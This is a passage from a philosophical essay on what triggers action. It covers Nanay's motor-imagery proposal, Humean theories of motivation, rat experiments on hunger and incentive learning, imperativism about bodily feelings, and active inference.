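The evidence about the pathway as a whole is better. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, a muscle responds more strongly if the person is imagining using it. Traverse, Lebon and Martin (2018), in *Corticospinal and Spinal Excitabilities Are Modulated during Motor Imagery*, confirmed this in twelve people who imagined pressing a foot downwards. *Optimal stimulation parameters for spinal and corticospinal excitabilities* calls this increase well established and the involvement of the spinal cord "more controversial".

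A larger response could come entirely from changes in the cortex, so it doesn't establish step 4 as Nanay states it. He could restate the argument in terms of the whole pathway without losing much. He may not have to, since *Superficial layers in M1 and beyond* (Lebon 2025) defends the view that imagined movements activate both the cortex and the spinal cord.

### More likely, but not yet certain

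The accumulator model of self-initiated movement can illustrate how imagery might make an action more likely without determining when it happens. Nanay doesn't use the model, and the numbers are again invented. In the earlier example, *x* hovered around 0.20 and the movement started when *x* reached 0.30. With those settings, *x* has a standard deviation of 0.10, so it would spend about 16 per cent of the time above 0.30 if nothing happened when it reached the threshold.

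Now suppose that imagining the reach makes the rest of the pathway so responsive that an *x* of 0.24 is enough to start the reach. *x* would be above that level about 34 per cent of the time. You would probably reach for the tea sooner, but noise would still determine exactly when.

Imagery might also make people less likely to move. People can imagine sprinting while they sit in an armchair, so something must keep them from moving. *Towards formal models of inhibitory mechanisms involved in motor imagery* (Nalborczyk, Longcamp and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations. Bach and colleagues suggest that the threshold for moving rises during imagery. The alternative is that the brain actively inhibits the movement while the person imagines it. On either view, something holds movement back during imagery, so we can't tell from the excitation alone whether a person is more or less likely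 to move.

Suppose you imagine reaching for the tea, the inhibition lapses for a moment, and your arm moves. The imagery helps explain why you reach for the tea rather than scratch your ear. But the lapse explains why you reach when you do, so it is at least as good a candidate for the trigger.

Inhibition also came up in The Brains Blog's 2021 *Symposium on Bence Nanay’s “Motor Imagery and Action Execution”*, which had commentaries by Wayne Christensen, Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie. Pacherie subtitled hers "When motor imagery goes rogue". Nanay called his reply to all three "Motor imagery vs. mental imagery", and the relation between motor and mental imagery matters a good deal for his view.

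### The remote control

Nanay's proposal is meant to cover actions whether or not people intend them beforehand. Suppose you have resolved to finish a grant proposal tonight, but you think of watching television and find yourself reaching for the remote. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, which means acting against your own judgement about what is best. Nanay suggests that motor imagery of picking up the remote helped to start the reach. He thinks motor imagery also explains why it is hard to stop playing a video game. While you play, your motor imagery is occupied with the game, which makes another round more likely than getting up.

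Nanay adds that simply seeing an object people are used to handling sets off imagery of handling it. So someone who wants to work should put the remote in a drawer, or at least avoid imagining using it. He presents this as an extension of Richard Holton's view that thinking about a temptation can weaken a person's resolve.

This advice is sensible whether or not Nanay is right about motor imagery. Seeing the remote may remind you how much you would like to watch something, and that stronger desire may make you reach. You may then have motor imagery of reaching *because* you want to reach. To separate these explanations, researchers could show people objects they often handle but have no wish to use, such as a stapler. If Nanay is right, people should sometimes find themselves reaching for the stapler too.

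Nanay had already used the example of the remote in *Every action is an emotional action* (2017), but there he argued that an emotion, perhaps an unconscious one, had interfered. His evidence was again spinal excitability, which he said emotions raise more reliably than motor imagery does. The two explanations are compatible, since both are partial. But if spinal excitability is what matters, it is not obvious why a theory of how actions start should give motor imagery special attention.

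### Pushing away pictures of alcohol

People recovering from an addiction often want very much not to relapse, and some relapse anyway. Nanay thinks his proposal explains a surprising result about how to help them. In 2011, Reinout Wiers and colleagues trained alcohol-dependent patients to push a joystick away when they saw a picture of alcohol and pull it towards them when they saw one of a soft drink. Other patients had sham training or none. *A Cigarette a Day Keeps the Goodies Away* reports that the patients had four training sessions before their normal inpatient treatment. A year later, the trained group reported 13 per cent less relapse than the others, and a later study with a larger sample replicated the effect.

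Wiers and colleagues very tentatively suggested that the training might have changed the patients' emotions. On Nanay's explanation, the patients learned to respond to the sight of alcohol with motor imagery of pushing it away. This imagery conflicts with reaching for a drink, so it makes the reach less likely to start.

One difficulty, which Nanay doesn't mention, is that pushing a joystick away and reaching for a glass are rather similar movements, since you extend your arm in both. They conflict only if we describe them by their effects, since pushing sends the alcohol away and reaching ends with it in your hand. Nanay might reply that only grasping and lifting matter, but the patients did not practise anything incompatible with those.

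The trained patients also showed the new tendency with pictures they had not seen before, and in a verbal test of how readily they associated alcohol with approach or avoidance. This suggests that they had learned something about alcohol more general than an arm movement, which might be closer to a changed attitude than to new motor imagery.

Later results are mixed. *Efficacy of a personalised alcohol approach bias modification smartphone app* notes that several randomised trials found that the training helped to prevent relapse when patients received it during residential treatment. But *Attempted Training of Alcohol Approach and Drinking Identity Associations* reports two studies that found no effect in American undergraduate drinkers, who, unlike the patients, had not sought treatment. If the training works only for people who are already trying to stop, its effect may depend on their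 motivation, which Nanay's explanation doesn't predict. On that explanation, imagery that conflicts with reaching should interfere with it whether or not the person has resolved to give up drinking.

A study by Spruyt and colleagues, discussed in *Should We Train Alcohol-Dependent Patients to Avoid Alcohol?* (Wiers, Gladwin and Rinck, 2013), is even harder to fit in. It included 40 abstaining patients and 40 people without a drinking problem. The patients already tended to avoid pictures of alcohol, and those with a stronger tendency to do so were more likely to relapse within three months. Perhaps the patients who found alcohol hardest to resist also had to avoid it most. The avoidance would then be a sign of their difficulty rather than its cause, and training people to avoid alcohol could still help. But Spruyt and colleagues fairly pointed out that it was unclear whether a change in automatic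 tendencies is what improves the outcome.

Nanay also holds that things connected with an addiction capture the addict's attention, and that this makes the motor imagery more intense. If so, retraining attention should also help. *Alcohol-Specific Computerized Interventions to Alter Cognitive Biases* includes two small studies of such training, each with 41 drinkers. In one, heavy drinkers in the trained group drank less over four weeks of training. In the other, four sessions made no difference to how much problem drinkers drank over the next three months.

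### Imagining the effect

The view that imagining an action can produce it is much older than Nanay's proposal. According to *ideomotor theory*, the idea of an act tends by itself to cause the act. William James summed up the theory in 1890: "We think the act, and it is done." Half a century earlier, the physiologist Johannes Müller wrote that the idea of a motion sends a current to the necessary muscles, independently of the will.

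Nanay denies that he holds this theory. In its modern versions, an image of an action's *effect*, such as the feel of the cup against your lips, starts the action. He says such an image does not involve processing in the motor cortex, so it isn't motor imagery. His claim is also weaker than James's, because he thinks imagery only makes the act more likely.

Bach and colleagues nearly reverse Nanay's view. They agree that imagining and acting are closely linked, but they think this is because people plan and start actions by imagining the effects they want, not because imagining is a motor process. They consider "motor imagery" a misleading name for imagining those effects. O'Shea and Bek (2024), in *The complex interplay between perception, cognition, and action*, accept that effects are essential to planning but still think that motor imagery is partly a motor process. Grosprêtre (2024),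 in *Motor imagery from brain to muscle*, adds that Bach and colleagues rely mostly on behavioural studies, although findings about the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord are also relevant.

A comment posted under the symposium asked whether we have sensory imagery every time we have motor imagery. Nanay later argued, in his 2023 book, that we do. If you imagine touching your laptop's camera, for example, you must also imagine how your finger would look there, or at least how your arm would feel. So whenever motor imagery makes an action more likely, an image of the effect is present too, and that image might be the cause.

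The reverse pliers from the studies of motor representation, which grip when you open your hand, could help decide between the two views. Suppose people imagine gripping a nut with ordinary pliers and then have to grip one with reverse pliers. If the imagined effect matters, they should start sooner than usual, because the effect is the same. If the imagined hand movement matters, they should start later, because they have to do the opposite of what they imagined.

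### Causes that do not motivate

Nanay concludes more generally that the mental states that cause an action can differ from those that motivate it. In Davidson's model, the belief and desire that give you a reason to act also cause you to act, and in later theories, intentions play both roles. But Nanay thinks motor imagery helps to cause your reach for the remote without being a reason to reach, and you usually can't find it by introspection.

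A follower of Davidson can accept most of this. Davidson claimed that the reason you act on is a cause of your action, not that it is the only one. If caffeine makes some of your reflexes more excitable, a strong coffee might also be a cause of your reach, even though it gives you no reason to watch television. Nanay agrees that his view doesn't threaten causal theories of action, since it only adds a link to the causal chain.

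Nanay does think that motor imagery, unlike coffee, is a mental state. Someone might object that it is just part of the machinery that produces movement, like the signals in a motor nerve. Nanay answers that we can become conscious of motor imagery by attending to it, which isn't true of those signals. This is a reasonable answer, though it works better for imagery that people sometimes notice than for imagery that researchers infer only from brain activity or eye movements.

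His claim that motor imagery is not a motivating state "by any account of motivation" is too strong given his other views. In the 2023 book, he argues that emotionally charged sensory imagery can motivate people, citing evidence that they are more likely to complete a task they have been putting off if they have imagined doing it in an emotionally charged way. Since he also holds that motor imagery always involves sensory imagery, some motor imagery will be accompanied by a motivating state. The causing and motivating states would then occur separately only when the imagery is emotionally neutral, and he had argued in 2017 that no action is completely without emotion.

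### Can the trigger have content after all?

In *Between Perception and Action* (2013), Nanay left room for a conative component that represents nothing. In the later book, Nanay calls motor imagery "undoubtedly a mental representation". If motor imagery is the conative component, then that component represents something, at least in the actions that imagery helps to start.

The two views are compatible if motor imagery only helps to start an action and something else is needed to trigger it. Motor imagery could then have all the content Nanay attributes to it, even if the state that finally moves us to act has none. Nanay had made a similar point about spinal excitability in the 2017 commentary, where he wrote that raising it does not move us to act but is a precondition for the state that does.

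But this solution makes it harder for Nanay to explain what changes when you reach for the tea, which is what he set out to do. If motor imagery only makes the reach more likely, you might have had it for the past minute, along with your thirst and your intention. Something else would then have to trigger the reach.

The effect of motor imagery also seems to depend on its content. A loud noise can release whatever movement you have prepared, but imagining one movement favours that movement and interferes with others. So motor imagery looks more like one of Bach's effective representations, which represent a movement to be made and help bring it about, than like Brand's conative component.

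## Whether a motivational state must represent anything

Many philosophers would reject Nanay's earlier suggestion that the conative component might represent nothing. They think that being moved to act means being moved *towards* something, and that a state without content could not determine what. Others find it easy to imagine a state that moves someone to act without representing anything.

### Describing, directing and pushing

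Suppose thirst inclines you to drink the tea. Your thirst might describe something, in which case it can be mistaken. Grzankowski (2021), in *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire*, divides theories on which desires describe something into two kinds. The first kind holds that wanting tea is judging that having it would be good, and the second that it is more like perceiving that it would be good. Alex Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends a view related to the first, that desires are beliefs about what you have reason to do. He thinks even hunger is compatible with this.

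Another possibility is that thirst directs you, as the command "Drink!" does. A command is never true or false, but you can obey it or fail to. (Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations would describe and direct at once.)

Alternatively, thirst may have no content and simply make you more likely to do things. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a theory like this in the 1940s (summarized in Burton and Balleine, 2022, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*). In his theory, an animal's tendency to respond is the strength of its habit multiplied by its *drive*. If a rat's habit of pressing a lever has strength 0.6 and its habit of pulling a chain has strength 0.3, doubling the drive doubles both tendencies, and the rat still favours the lever by two to one. Hull thought that hunger, thirst and other needs all add to a single drive, so the drive is not *for*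 food or water.

Early experiments gave Hull some support. Rats that had learned a response when hungry kept making it when they were thirsty instead, and even a mild electric shock could strengthen it. But one need substitutes for another, or adds to it, only up to a point, so the evidence is against a single drive behind all behavior. Hull's theory was still coherent, which suggests that a state can count as motivational without having content.

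To choose between the three options, we need a test for whether a state has content. A reasonable test is whether the state can be correct or incorrect, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and whether this helps explain what the state does. The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet on its own. You could call a rolling stone "satisfied" when it reaches the bottom of a hill, but this would add nothing to the explanation, since gravity and the slope already account for its motion.

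Your perception of the cup counts as a description because it can be correct or incorrect. As Nanay says of pragmatic representations, it guides your hand well if it is correct and badly if it is not. A strong coffee you drank earlier may also contribute to your reach, but it does not represent anything, because it cannot be mistaken, as a belief can, or satisfied, as a desire can.

Satisfying a state is not the same as getting rid of it. Bertrand Russell proposed, roughly, that you desire whatever would end your restlessness. Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if you wanted an apple and someone took away your appetite by punching you in the stomach, you would turn out to have wanted the punch. A state can also be satisfied without going away. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, imagines an organism that is always hungry and eats continually, much as we breathe. Eating never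 makes it less hungry, yet hunger still makes it eat.

### Michael Smith's argument from goals

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) gives the best-known argument that motivation requires content. The argument concerns *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain an action by showing what the agent was after, whether or not the action was justified.

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
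2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. Therefore, to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

Step 1 is hard to deny. If you reached for the cup because you wanted a drink, then getting a drink was your goal. Step 2 applies the idea of direction of fit, illustrated by the shopper who is supposed to make his basket match his list. Most of the controversy is about step 3, since it isn't obvious that desires are the only states the world must fit.

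Smith's defence of step 3 depends on his view that a desire is a set of dispositions. If you see that your cup is empty, a belief that there is tea in it tends to disappear, but a desire for there to be tea in it tends to remain and disposes you to fill the cup. Smith rejects the view that a desire is a kind of feeling, partly because people want many things without feeling anything, and partly because a mere feeling would have no content.

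Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe desires as dispositions to act in certain ways *given certain beliefs*. This gives desires their content. If you want tea and believe it is in the cup, you reach for the cup. If you believe it is in a flask, you unscrew the lid. The two movements have little in common except that each would get you tea if your belief were true, so tea is what you want.

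On this account, step 3 is close to true by definition, since "a state that the world must fit" and "a desire" both mean a state that disposes you to change the world in a certain way. Smith noticed that hopes and wishes also seem to be states that the world must fit, and he was content to replace "desire" with Davidson's broader "pro-attitude". The MIT notes warn that this could make the theory trivial. If anything that gets people to act counts as a desire, nobody can act without one, but then Hull's drive would also count.

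Smith can avoid this result by insisting on desire's connection with beliefs. Hull's drive only makes a rat do more vigorously whatever it was already inclined to do. It doesn't make the rat do different things depending on where it believes the food is. But if desires must be flexible in this way, only observation can show whether a flexible state lies behind every action.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. In step 2 it is naturally read as stating a norm, since someone with a shopping list has a goal even if he is too depressed to leave the house. Smith's account makes step 3 plausible only if "must" describes what the person is disposed to do. The argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in both steps, but either reading makes one of them harder to accept.

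Smith also needs to rule out a state that is both a belief and a desire. He calls such a state incoherent because it would have to tend both to disappear and to persist when you perceived that its content was false. This argument works if the belief and the desire have the same content. But his opponents usually have in mind something like the judgement that it would be good to drink the tea, which also moves you to drink it. Perceiving that you haven't drunk the tea gives you no reason to abandon that judgement. Philip Pettit replied within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments neither identify the central issue nor settle it.

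For the question about triggers, the scope of Smith's argument matters more than any of these objections. His conclusion is about motivating reasons. If a push without content got your arm moving, it would not be your reason for reaching, but Smith's argument gives no grounds for denying that it happened. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, on which action requires a desire and a belief about means and ends, but no other mental state. He would have to deny that action also requires a contentless mental trigger.

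### Hume on thirst

Philosophers call these theories "Humean" because of David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. In the next paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (2.3.3), Hume seems to deny that passions have content. He says that a passion is an "original existence" and not a copy of anything else. When he is angry, he has "no more a reference to any other object" than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

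Hume argued that a passion cannot conflict with reason. Ideas can conflict with reason because they are copies, and a copy can fail to match what it represents. A passion isn't a copy, so it has nothing to match. We can call it unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it depends on a false belief, such as the belief that there is tea in the pot.

Taken literally, Hume's passage is hard to accept. Anger, unlike being five feet tall, is directed at someone and is about something. Hume's own theory of pride, earlier in the same book, gives pride an object, the self. Annette Baier, one of his most sympathetic readers, thought the passage silly.

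On a more charitable reading, Hume denied only that passions *describe* anything, which is all his argument requires. The command "Drink!" is not a copy of anything and cannot conflict with the facts, but it is about drinking. On this reading, Hume leaves open whether passions direct us and does not support the idea that they have no content.

Some of Hume's remarks suggest a third reading, on which the passion is a feeling without an object, and an accompanying idea supplies the object. Your thirst would move you to act, and the thought of tea would determine what you act to get. This is close to Brand's division between a conative component and a cognitive one. But Hume would then have to explain why thirst combines so readily with thoughts of drinks and so rarely with thoughts of unrelated things. He could say that we are made this way or that we learn it, and for thirst and hunger, experiments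 can help to decide which.

### What rats learn by eating

Before asking whether hunger is a desire, we need some way to tell what an animal wants from what it is merely in the habit of doing. Psychologists use *outcome devaluation*. *Preference vs Aversion* sets out the standard procedure:

1. A rat learns that pressing a lever produces a sugar solution, which is new to it.
2. In a different chamber, the experimenters give the rat an aversion to the sugar by making it ill.
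3. The rat returns to the lever, which now produces nothing.

A rat that presses the lever out of habit will press as much as before, because nothing bad has ever followed the pressing. If it presses less, it must be combining its memory of what the lever produced with that outcome's present value. The lever has to be disconnected for the test, because otherwise the rat might press less just because each press now produced something nasty.

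*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a related test in which experimenters start to give the food whether or not the rat presses, and the rat presses less. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* connects the two tests with the belief–desire model. A rat that responds to changes in what its action produces has something like a belief, and a rat that responds to changes in the value of the outcome has something like a desire. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters using the devaluation test may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they don't reduce the value of the outcome enough.

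In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson made some rats ill straight after they had sugar, which gave them an aversion to it, and others after a delay, which did not. Before the test, half of each group tasted the sugar again and half tasted water. Only the rats that had become ill straight away *and* had tasted the sugar again pressed the lever less. The other rats with an aversion kept working for sugar that they would have found disgusting.

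*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* retells a similar experience Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

Thirst seems to work in the same way. In another experiment, hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though they were thirsty and had learned that the lever produced a drink. Other rats had earlier been given sugar water while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. In the test, they pressed the lever much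 more than they pulled the chain. Both groups were thirsty and had learned the same things about the lever, but only the second group had found out what sugar water is like when you are thirsty.

Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. Burton and Balleine report the same pattern for hunger. Rats that learned to press for food when hungry do not immediately press less when full, and rats that learned when full do not immediately press more when hungry. They change how much they press only after eating that food in the new state. Similar results exist for drugs, warmth and sex.

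The pattern has an important exception, which appeared when Balleine tested rats in a state in which they had not yet eaten the food. To get the food, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a flap.

| State during training | State during the test | Lever pressing | Opening the flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Frequent | Rare |
| Full | Hungry | Infrequent | Frequent |

So hunger affected one action immediately and the other only after further experience, although both were steps towards the same food. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, conclude that states like hunger control action through two processes. In one, cues that the animal associates with the food prompt it to act. In the other, incentive learning, the animal comes to value the food more or less than before.

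### Is hunger a desire?

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, draws a philosophical conclusion from experiments of this kind, particularly some that Dickinson and G. R. Dawson published in 1988. His argument can be reconstructed as follows.

1. If you desire an outcome and know that an action will produce it, you are at once more inclined to perform the action.
2. A rat that becomes hungry, and knows that a lever produces food, is not at once more inclined to press it.
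3. The rat becomes more inclined to press only after it has eaten the food while hungry.
4. Hunger therefore influences such actions indirectly, by changing how rewarding the food is when the rat eats it.
5. So hunger and desires influence action in different ways, and hunger is not a desire.

On this view, the rat does have a desire for food, but it is a separate state, which hunger helps the rat to acquire.

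A defender of the belief–desire model can object to the move from step 2 to step 5. Perhaps the thirsty rats wanted to quench their thirst but didn't know that sugar water would do it, so they had the desire but lacked the belief. This is a good objection if thirst is a desire for relief. But Matthen, Butlin's main critic, can't make it, because he holds that hunger is a desire simply to eat. His dog, he says, eats without knowing that eating will make it less hungry. On this view, a rat that wants to eat and knows that the lever produces pellets already has every belief it needs.

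Matthen does not discuss this difficulty directly. He thinks his disagreement with Butlin is about what it takes for one desire to derive from another. But his theory suggests an answer. He distinguishes hunger, which governs when and how much an animal eats, from its likes and dislikes, which govern what it eats. The untrained rats may have wanted to eat without yet liking these particular pellets. However, this answer has trouble explaining why they opened the flap to get them.

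Matthen's positive case starts from everyday examples. You have had only a cup of coffee since seven, and it is now one o'clock. Normally you notice that you are hungry and eat. If you are absorbed in a difficult article, you may not notice, and then your hunger has no effect. If you notice but have to examine a doctoral student, you put off lunch without much struggle. He infers that hunger is unlike a habit or a compulsion, because it acts through your awareness of it and you can weigh it against other reasons.

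These observations seem right, but Butlin could accept them. You have eaten lunch while hungry thousands of times, so noticing your hunger might call up a desire for lunch that you acquired long ago. Because hunger and the desire to eat nearly always occur together in adults, rats with controlled histories are useful here. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had already eaten when deprived of it, and the same was true of thirsty pups and water. This would be surprising if hunger were a desire to eat from the start.

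An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge suggests the opposite. Whenever a small stick came out of the wall, a device squirted intensely salty water into a rat's mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the stick. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that produce the state of severe salt deprivation. The next time the stick appeared, the rats rushed over and gnawed it, even though they had never needed salt before and so had never learned what satisfied that need.

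*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* suggests the delay explains the difference. The salt came as soon as the stick withdrew, whereas a rat at a lever has to walk over to the food and open the flap. A later experiment found that incentive learning matters a little for nearly immediate outcomes and more for distant ones. If so, the difference between hunger and desire is less sharp than Butlin suggests. He could reply that most actions mix two processes in different proportions, only one of which involves desire.

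It also matters what we mean by "desire". In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) says that Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that an animal desires something if its reward system would treat that thing as a reward when the animal received it. A hungry rat that has never eaten while hungry seems to meet this condition, since the food will be rewarding when it comes. Pober's theory requires the reward system to *expect* the thing to be rewarding, which it does only after the rat has eaten while hungry. I don't see how we could choose between these definitions from the experiments alone. But only an expectation could explain why the rat presses the lever now, so Pober's definition is better suited to a theory of what causes actions.

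Even if Butlin is right, it doesn't follow that hunger has no content, because many states that are not desires have content.

### Commands from the body

*Imperativism* is the view that some bodily feelings have the content of commands. It is a middle position because it gives these feelings content but denies that they describe anything. Colin Klein developed it for pain in *What the Body Commands* (2015). If you sprain your ankle, he thinks, the content of the pain is a command to protect the ankle, not a report of damage. He treats hunger and thirst the same way, and Richard Hall had earlier said something similar about itches.

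The view fits the findings on hunger in rats better than might be expected. Eating satisfies a command to eat, and an animal could follow that command when food is within reach even if it couldn't use it to evaluate a lever across the room. Hunger would then affect pushing the flap at once and pressing the lever only after experience, as Balleine found.

Matthen objects that a command gives you a reason to act only if you accept the authority of whoever issues it. Klein agrees, and says that we accept the body as an authority. Matthen thinks that hunger gives you a reason to eat whether or not you accept any authority, and his dog eats without having a view about its body's authority. Klein might answer that accepting an authority need not involve a view, and could just consist in being disposed to obey. That would account for the dog, but then much of the motivation would come from the disposition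 to obey.

*Pain asymbolia* is a more vivid example of the same point. People with the condition say that they feel pain, but they don't mind it and do little to protect themselves. Klein's explanation is that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the usual way, so the command no longer moves them. If this is right, a state can have imperative content without motivating the person who has it. Someone who hoped that a command would both represent and motivate in a single state still has to explain how it motivates.

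Klein and Hall also deny that hunger belongs to you in the way that beliefs and desires do, because it comes unbidden and not through reasoning. Matthen replies that people reason *from* hunger even though they don't reason their way to it. This seems correct, and it is compatible with either view of hunger's content, since people also reason from orders.

Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward proposed in *More of me! Less of me!* (2019) that a pleasant experience has the content "more of me" and an unpleasant one "less of me". Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure instead has descriptive content, and that it represents value. On his view, pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism. This explains its role in decisions and learning, and that role determines when it is correct. His reasoning closely matches the second half of the test for content.

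The two accounts differ over an artificial sweetener that tastes good but gives you no energy. On Carruthers's view, the pleasure may well be mistaken, but on the imperative view it cannot be, because it is a command that you satisfy by taking another sip. The imperative view explains the next sip more directly, while Carruthers's view better explains why evolution gave us the pleasure. Many philosophers prefer to analyse pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that you want to continue. Kinakin argues in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that they cannot combine this analysis with the popular theory that the conscious character of an experience consists in what it represents.

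### Predictions instead of desires

A more radical proposal keeps the content but removes the desires. According to *active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by changing the input, as in action. When you reach for the cup, your brain predicts the sensations you would have if your arm were already stretched out. Because it isn't, there is a mismatch, which your reflexes remove by moving the arm. Andy Clark called this picture a "desert landscape" because it seems to contain expectations but no goals or rewards.

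In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argue that the conflict is mostly superficial. They distinguish models of motor control, like the account of the arm just given, from models of decisions. Motor models need not include desires, but decision models do, under a different name in the mathematics.

In a decision model, the agent considers several courses of action and predicts the outcomes of each. It also has a second probability distribution over outcomes, its "prior preferences". Leaving aside a further term that favours seeking information, the agent chooses the action for which the following quantity is smallest:

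risk = Σ *q*(*o*) ln [*q*(*o*) / *p*(*o*)]

Here *o* is an outcome, *q* is its probability given the action, and *p* is its probability according to the preferences. The quantity measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Suppose reaching gives you a 95 per cent chance of a sip of tea and continuing to type gives you a 5 per cent chance.

| Action | Predicted: sip, no sip | Risk if *p* is 0.9, 0.1 | Risk if *p* is 0.5, 0.5 |
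|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Go on typing | 0.05, 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.49 |

The agent reaches with the first set of preferences and is indifferent with the second. The predictions are the same in both columns, so *p* alone makes the difference, and it does what we would expect of a desire for tea. Although *p* is called a probability, it isn't a forecast, because an agent that nearly always goes without tea could keep *p* at 0.9 and would then keep trying to get some. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer illustrate this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons, and they identify what each agent wants and how strongly it wants it.

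The argument about decision models is convincing, but it is less clear that the motor models contain no desires. The prediction that your arm is stretched out persists despite evidence that it isn't, and it causes the arm to stretch out. On Michael Smith's account of how beliefs and desires differ, that makes the prediction look like a desire. But unlike wanting tea, it doesn't combine with beliefs about means. It drives the reflexes directly, and you could not fulfil it in any other way. Whether to call it a desire therefore depends on how much flexibility a desire requires. Either way, it has content, since it specifies where the arm is to be.

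Burton and Balleine think that habits, goal-directed actions and responses to cues follow different rules, and they are unconvinced by attempts, such as active inference, to describe them all in one language. The rats illustrate the problem. If a single *p* for pellets controlled everything a hungry rat did, then its treatment of the lever and the flap should have changed together when it became hungry. A modeller could give the rat several sets of preferences and might well reproduce the results, but the model would then need the same distinctions that the psychologists had drawn without it.

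### Four candidates for content

The threshold crossing in the accumulator model is neither correct nor mistaken about anything. Calling it unsatisfied when somebody holds your arm down explains no more than calling a domino unsatisfied when it fails to knock over the next one. The crossing therefore has no content, even if the intention that supplies the steady push towards it does.

The timing signal in the monkeys' motor cortex is harder to classify. It did not represent which reach to make, but it might have the content "now" or "ready". It could then be wrong by coming too soon, as some of the starts in Haith's experiment did. That error would explain something only if it affected what happens later, for example by making the next start more cautious. People do seem to adjust their usual starting times, but nobody has shown that they correct the signal itself. For now, a signal with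 no content explains the recordings equally well.

Hunger is hard to understand as a description of the body's need for food. It often comes at your usual mealtime, before your body is short of energy, and Matthen notes that some drugs for diabetes and psychosis cause it as a side effect. The description would be wrong in these cases, but you would eat just the same. Hunger is easier to understand as a direction to eat, because it makes an animal respond to food in particular and not to whatever is nearby, which Hull's drive could not explain. But something that merely switched on a fixed set of responses to food might have the same effect, so the case that hunger represents anything is only moderately strong. The case is stronger for the desire for food that an animal acquires by eating when hungry, because the animal can pursue food with a lever, a chain or anything else it has learned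 to use.

An intention to drink now clearly passes the test. You satisfy it by drinking, and its being unsatisfied explains why you get up and put the kettle on if the cup turns out to be empty. Similarly, William James's patient was surprised that his arm had not moved, which makes sense only if he had meant to raise it. The content does not explain why the intention to drink arose between these two sentences rather than the previous two. If a threshold crossing explains the timing, then an event without content caused a state that has content.

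## The argument that action needs neither beliefs nor desires

Your reach for the tea can't show that people act without beliefs and desires, because you had both, and the puzzle was only that they didn't explain the timing. Nanay thinks that other actions need no beliefs or desires at all. His argument is roughly this:

1. An action needs a representational component and a trigger.
2. The representational component is not a belief.
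3. The trigger is not a desire.
4. Some actions need no other mental states.
5. So some actions need neither a belief nor a desire.

Premises 2 and 3 need to be true only of the actions that premise 4 describes, so desires could trigger many other actions without undermining the argument. Premise 1 is less important than it seems, because Gallagher, who doubts that actions need their own representations, could reject it and still accept the conclusion.

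Nanay defends premise 2 at length by arguing that pragmatic representations are perceptual states, but he says very little in support of premise 3. In *Between Perception and Action*, he claims that the only *representational* state an action needs is a pragmatic representation, and that the trigger "may not even have representational content". He declines to say more because he thinks he would first have to solve the problem of free will. But his claim leaves open the possibility that the trigger has content, in which case it could be a desire.

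The accumulator model gives premise 3 some support, because a quantity's crossing a threshold is not a desire, but it also casts doubt on premise 4. With the invented settings used earlier, removing the steady push would reduce the share of time that *x* could spend above the threshold from about 16 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If a desire supplies the push, the action would hardly ever happen without that desire, even though the trigger isn't a desire.

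One of Nanay's bolder claims is that *most* human actions, and probably all the actions of animals and small children, need neither beliefs nor desires. The claim about animals looks too strong, since rats that stop working for a food they have learned to dislike seem to act on something like a belief and a desire. The claim about people is hard to assess because it depends on how we count actions. Making breakfast is one action or forty, depending on whether opening the cupboard and picking up the spoon count separately.

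The other claim is that beliefs and desires are never enough, even for complex actions. On a mild reading, this is easy to accept. However long you deliberate about the rain, you still have to represent where the umbrella is and how wide to open your hand. In *Beyond Belief and Desire*, Michael Smith also holds that the pair is not enough, but because even the simplest actions require you to exercise a capacity to be instrumentally rational as well. Nanay also has a more radical reading in mind, on which beliefs and desires don't explain even our decisions.

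### A pin, a walk and a restless tongue

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James describes noticing a pin on the floor and picking it up without interrupting his conversation. He makes "no express resolve", and seeing the pin and having a "fleeting notion of the act" seem to be enough. This is an exception to his account of willing at the start of the same chapter, where he says that a person wills something when they desire it and believe it is in their power.

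Nanay admits that James's example doesn't rule out an unconscious belief. He also suggests that the perception might be the representational component and the fleeting notion the trigger. But a notion *of the act* has content, so this reading makes the trigger look more like an intention than like something that merely sets off the action.

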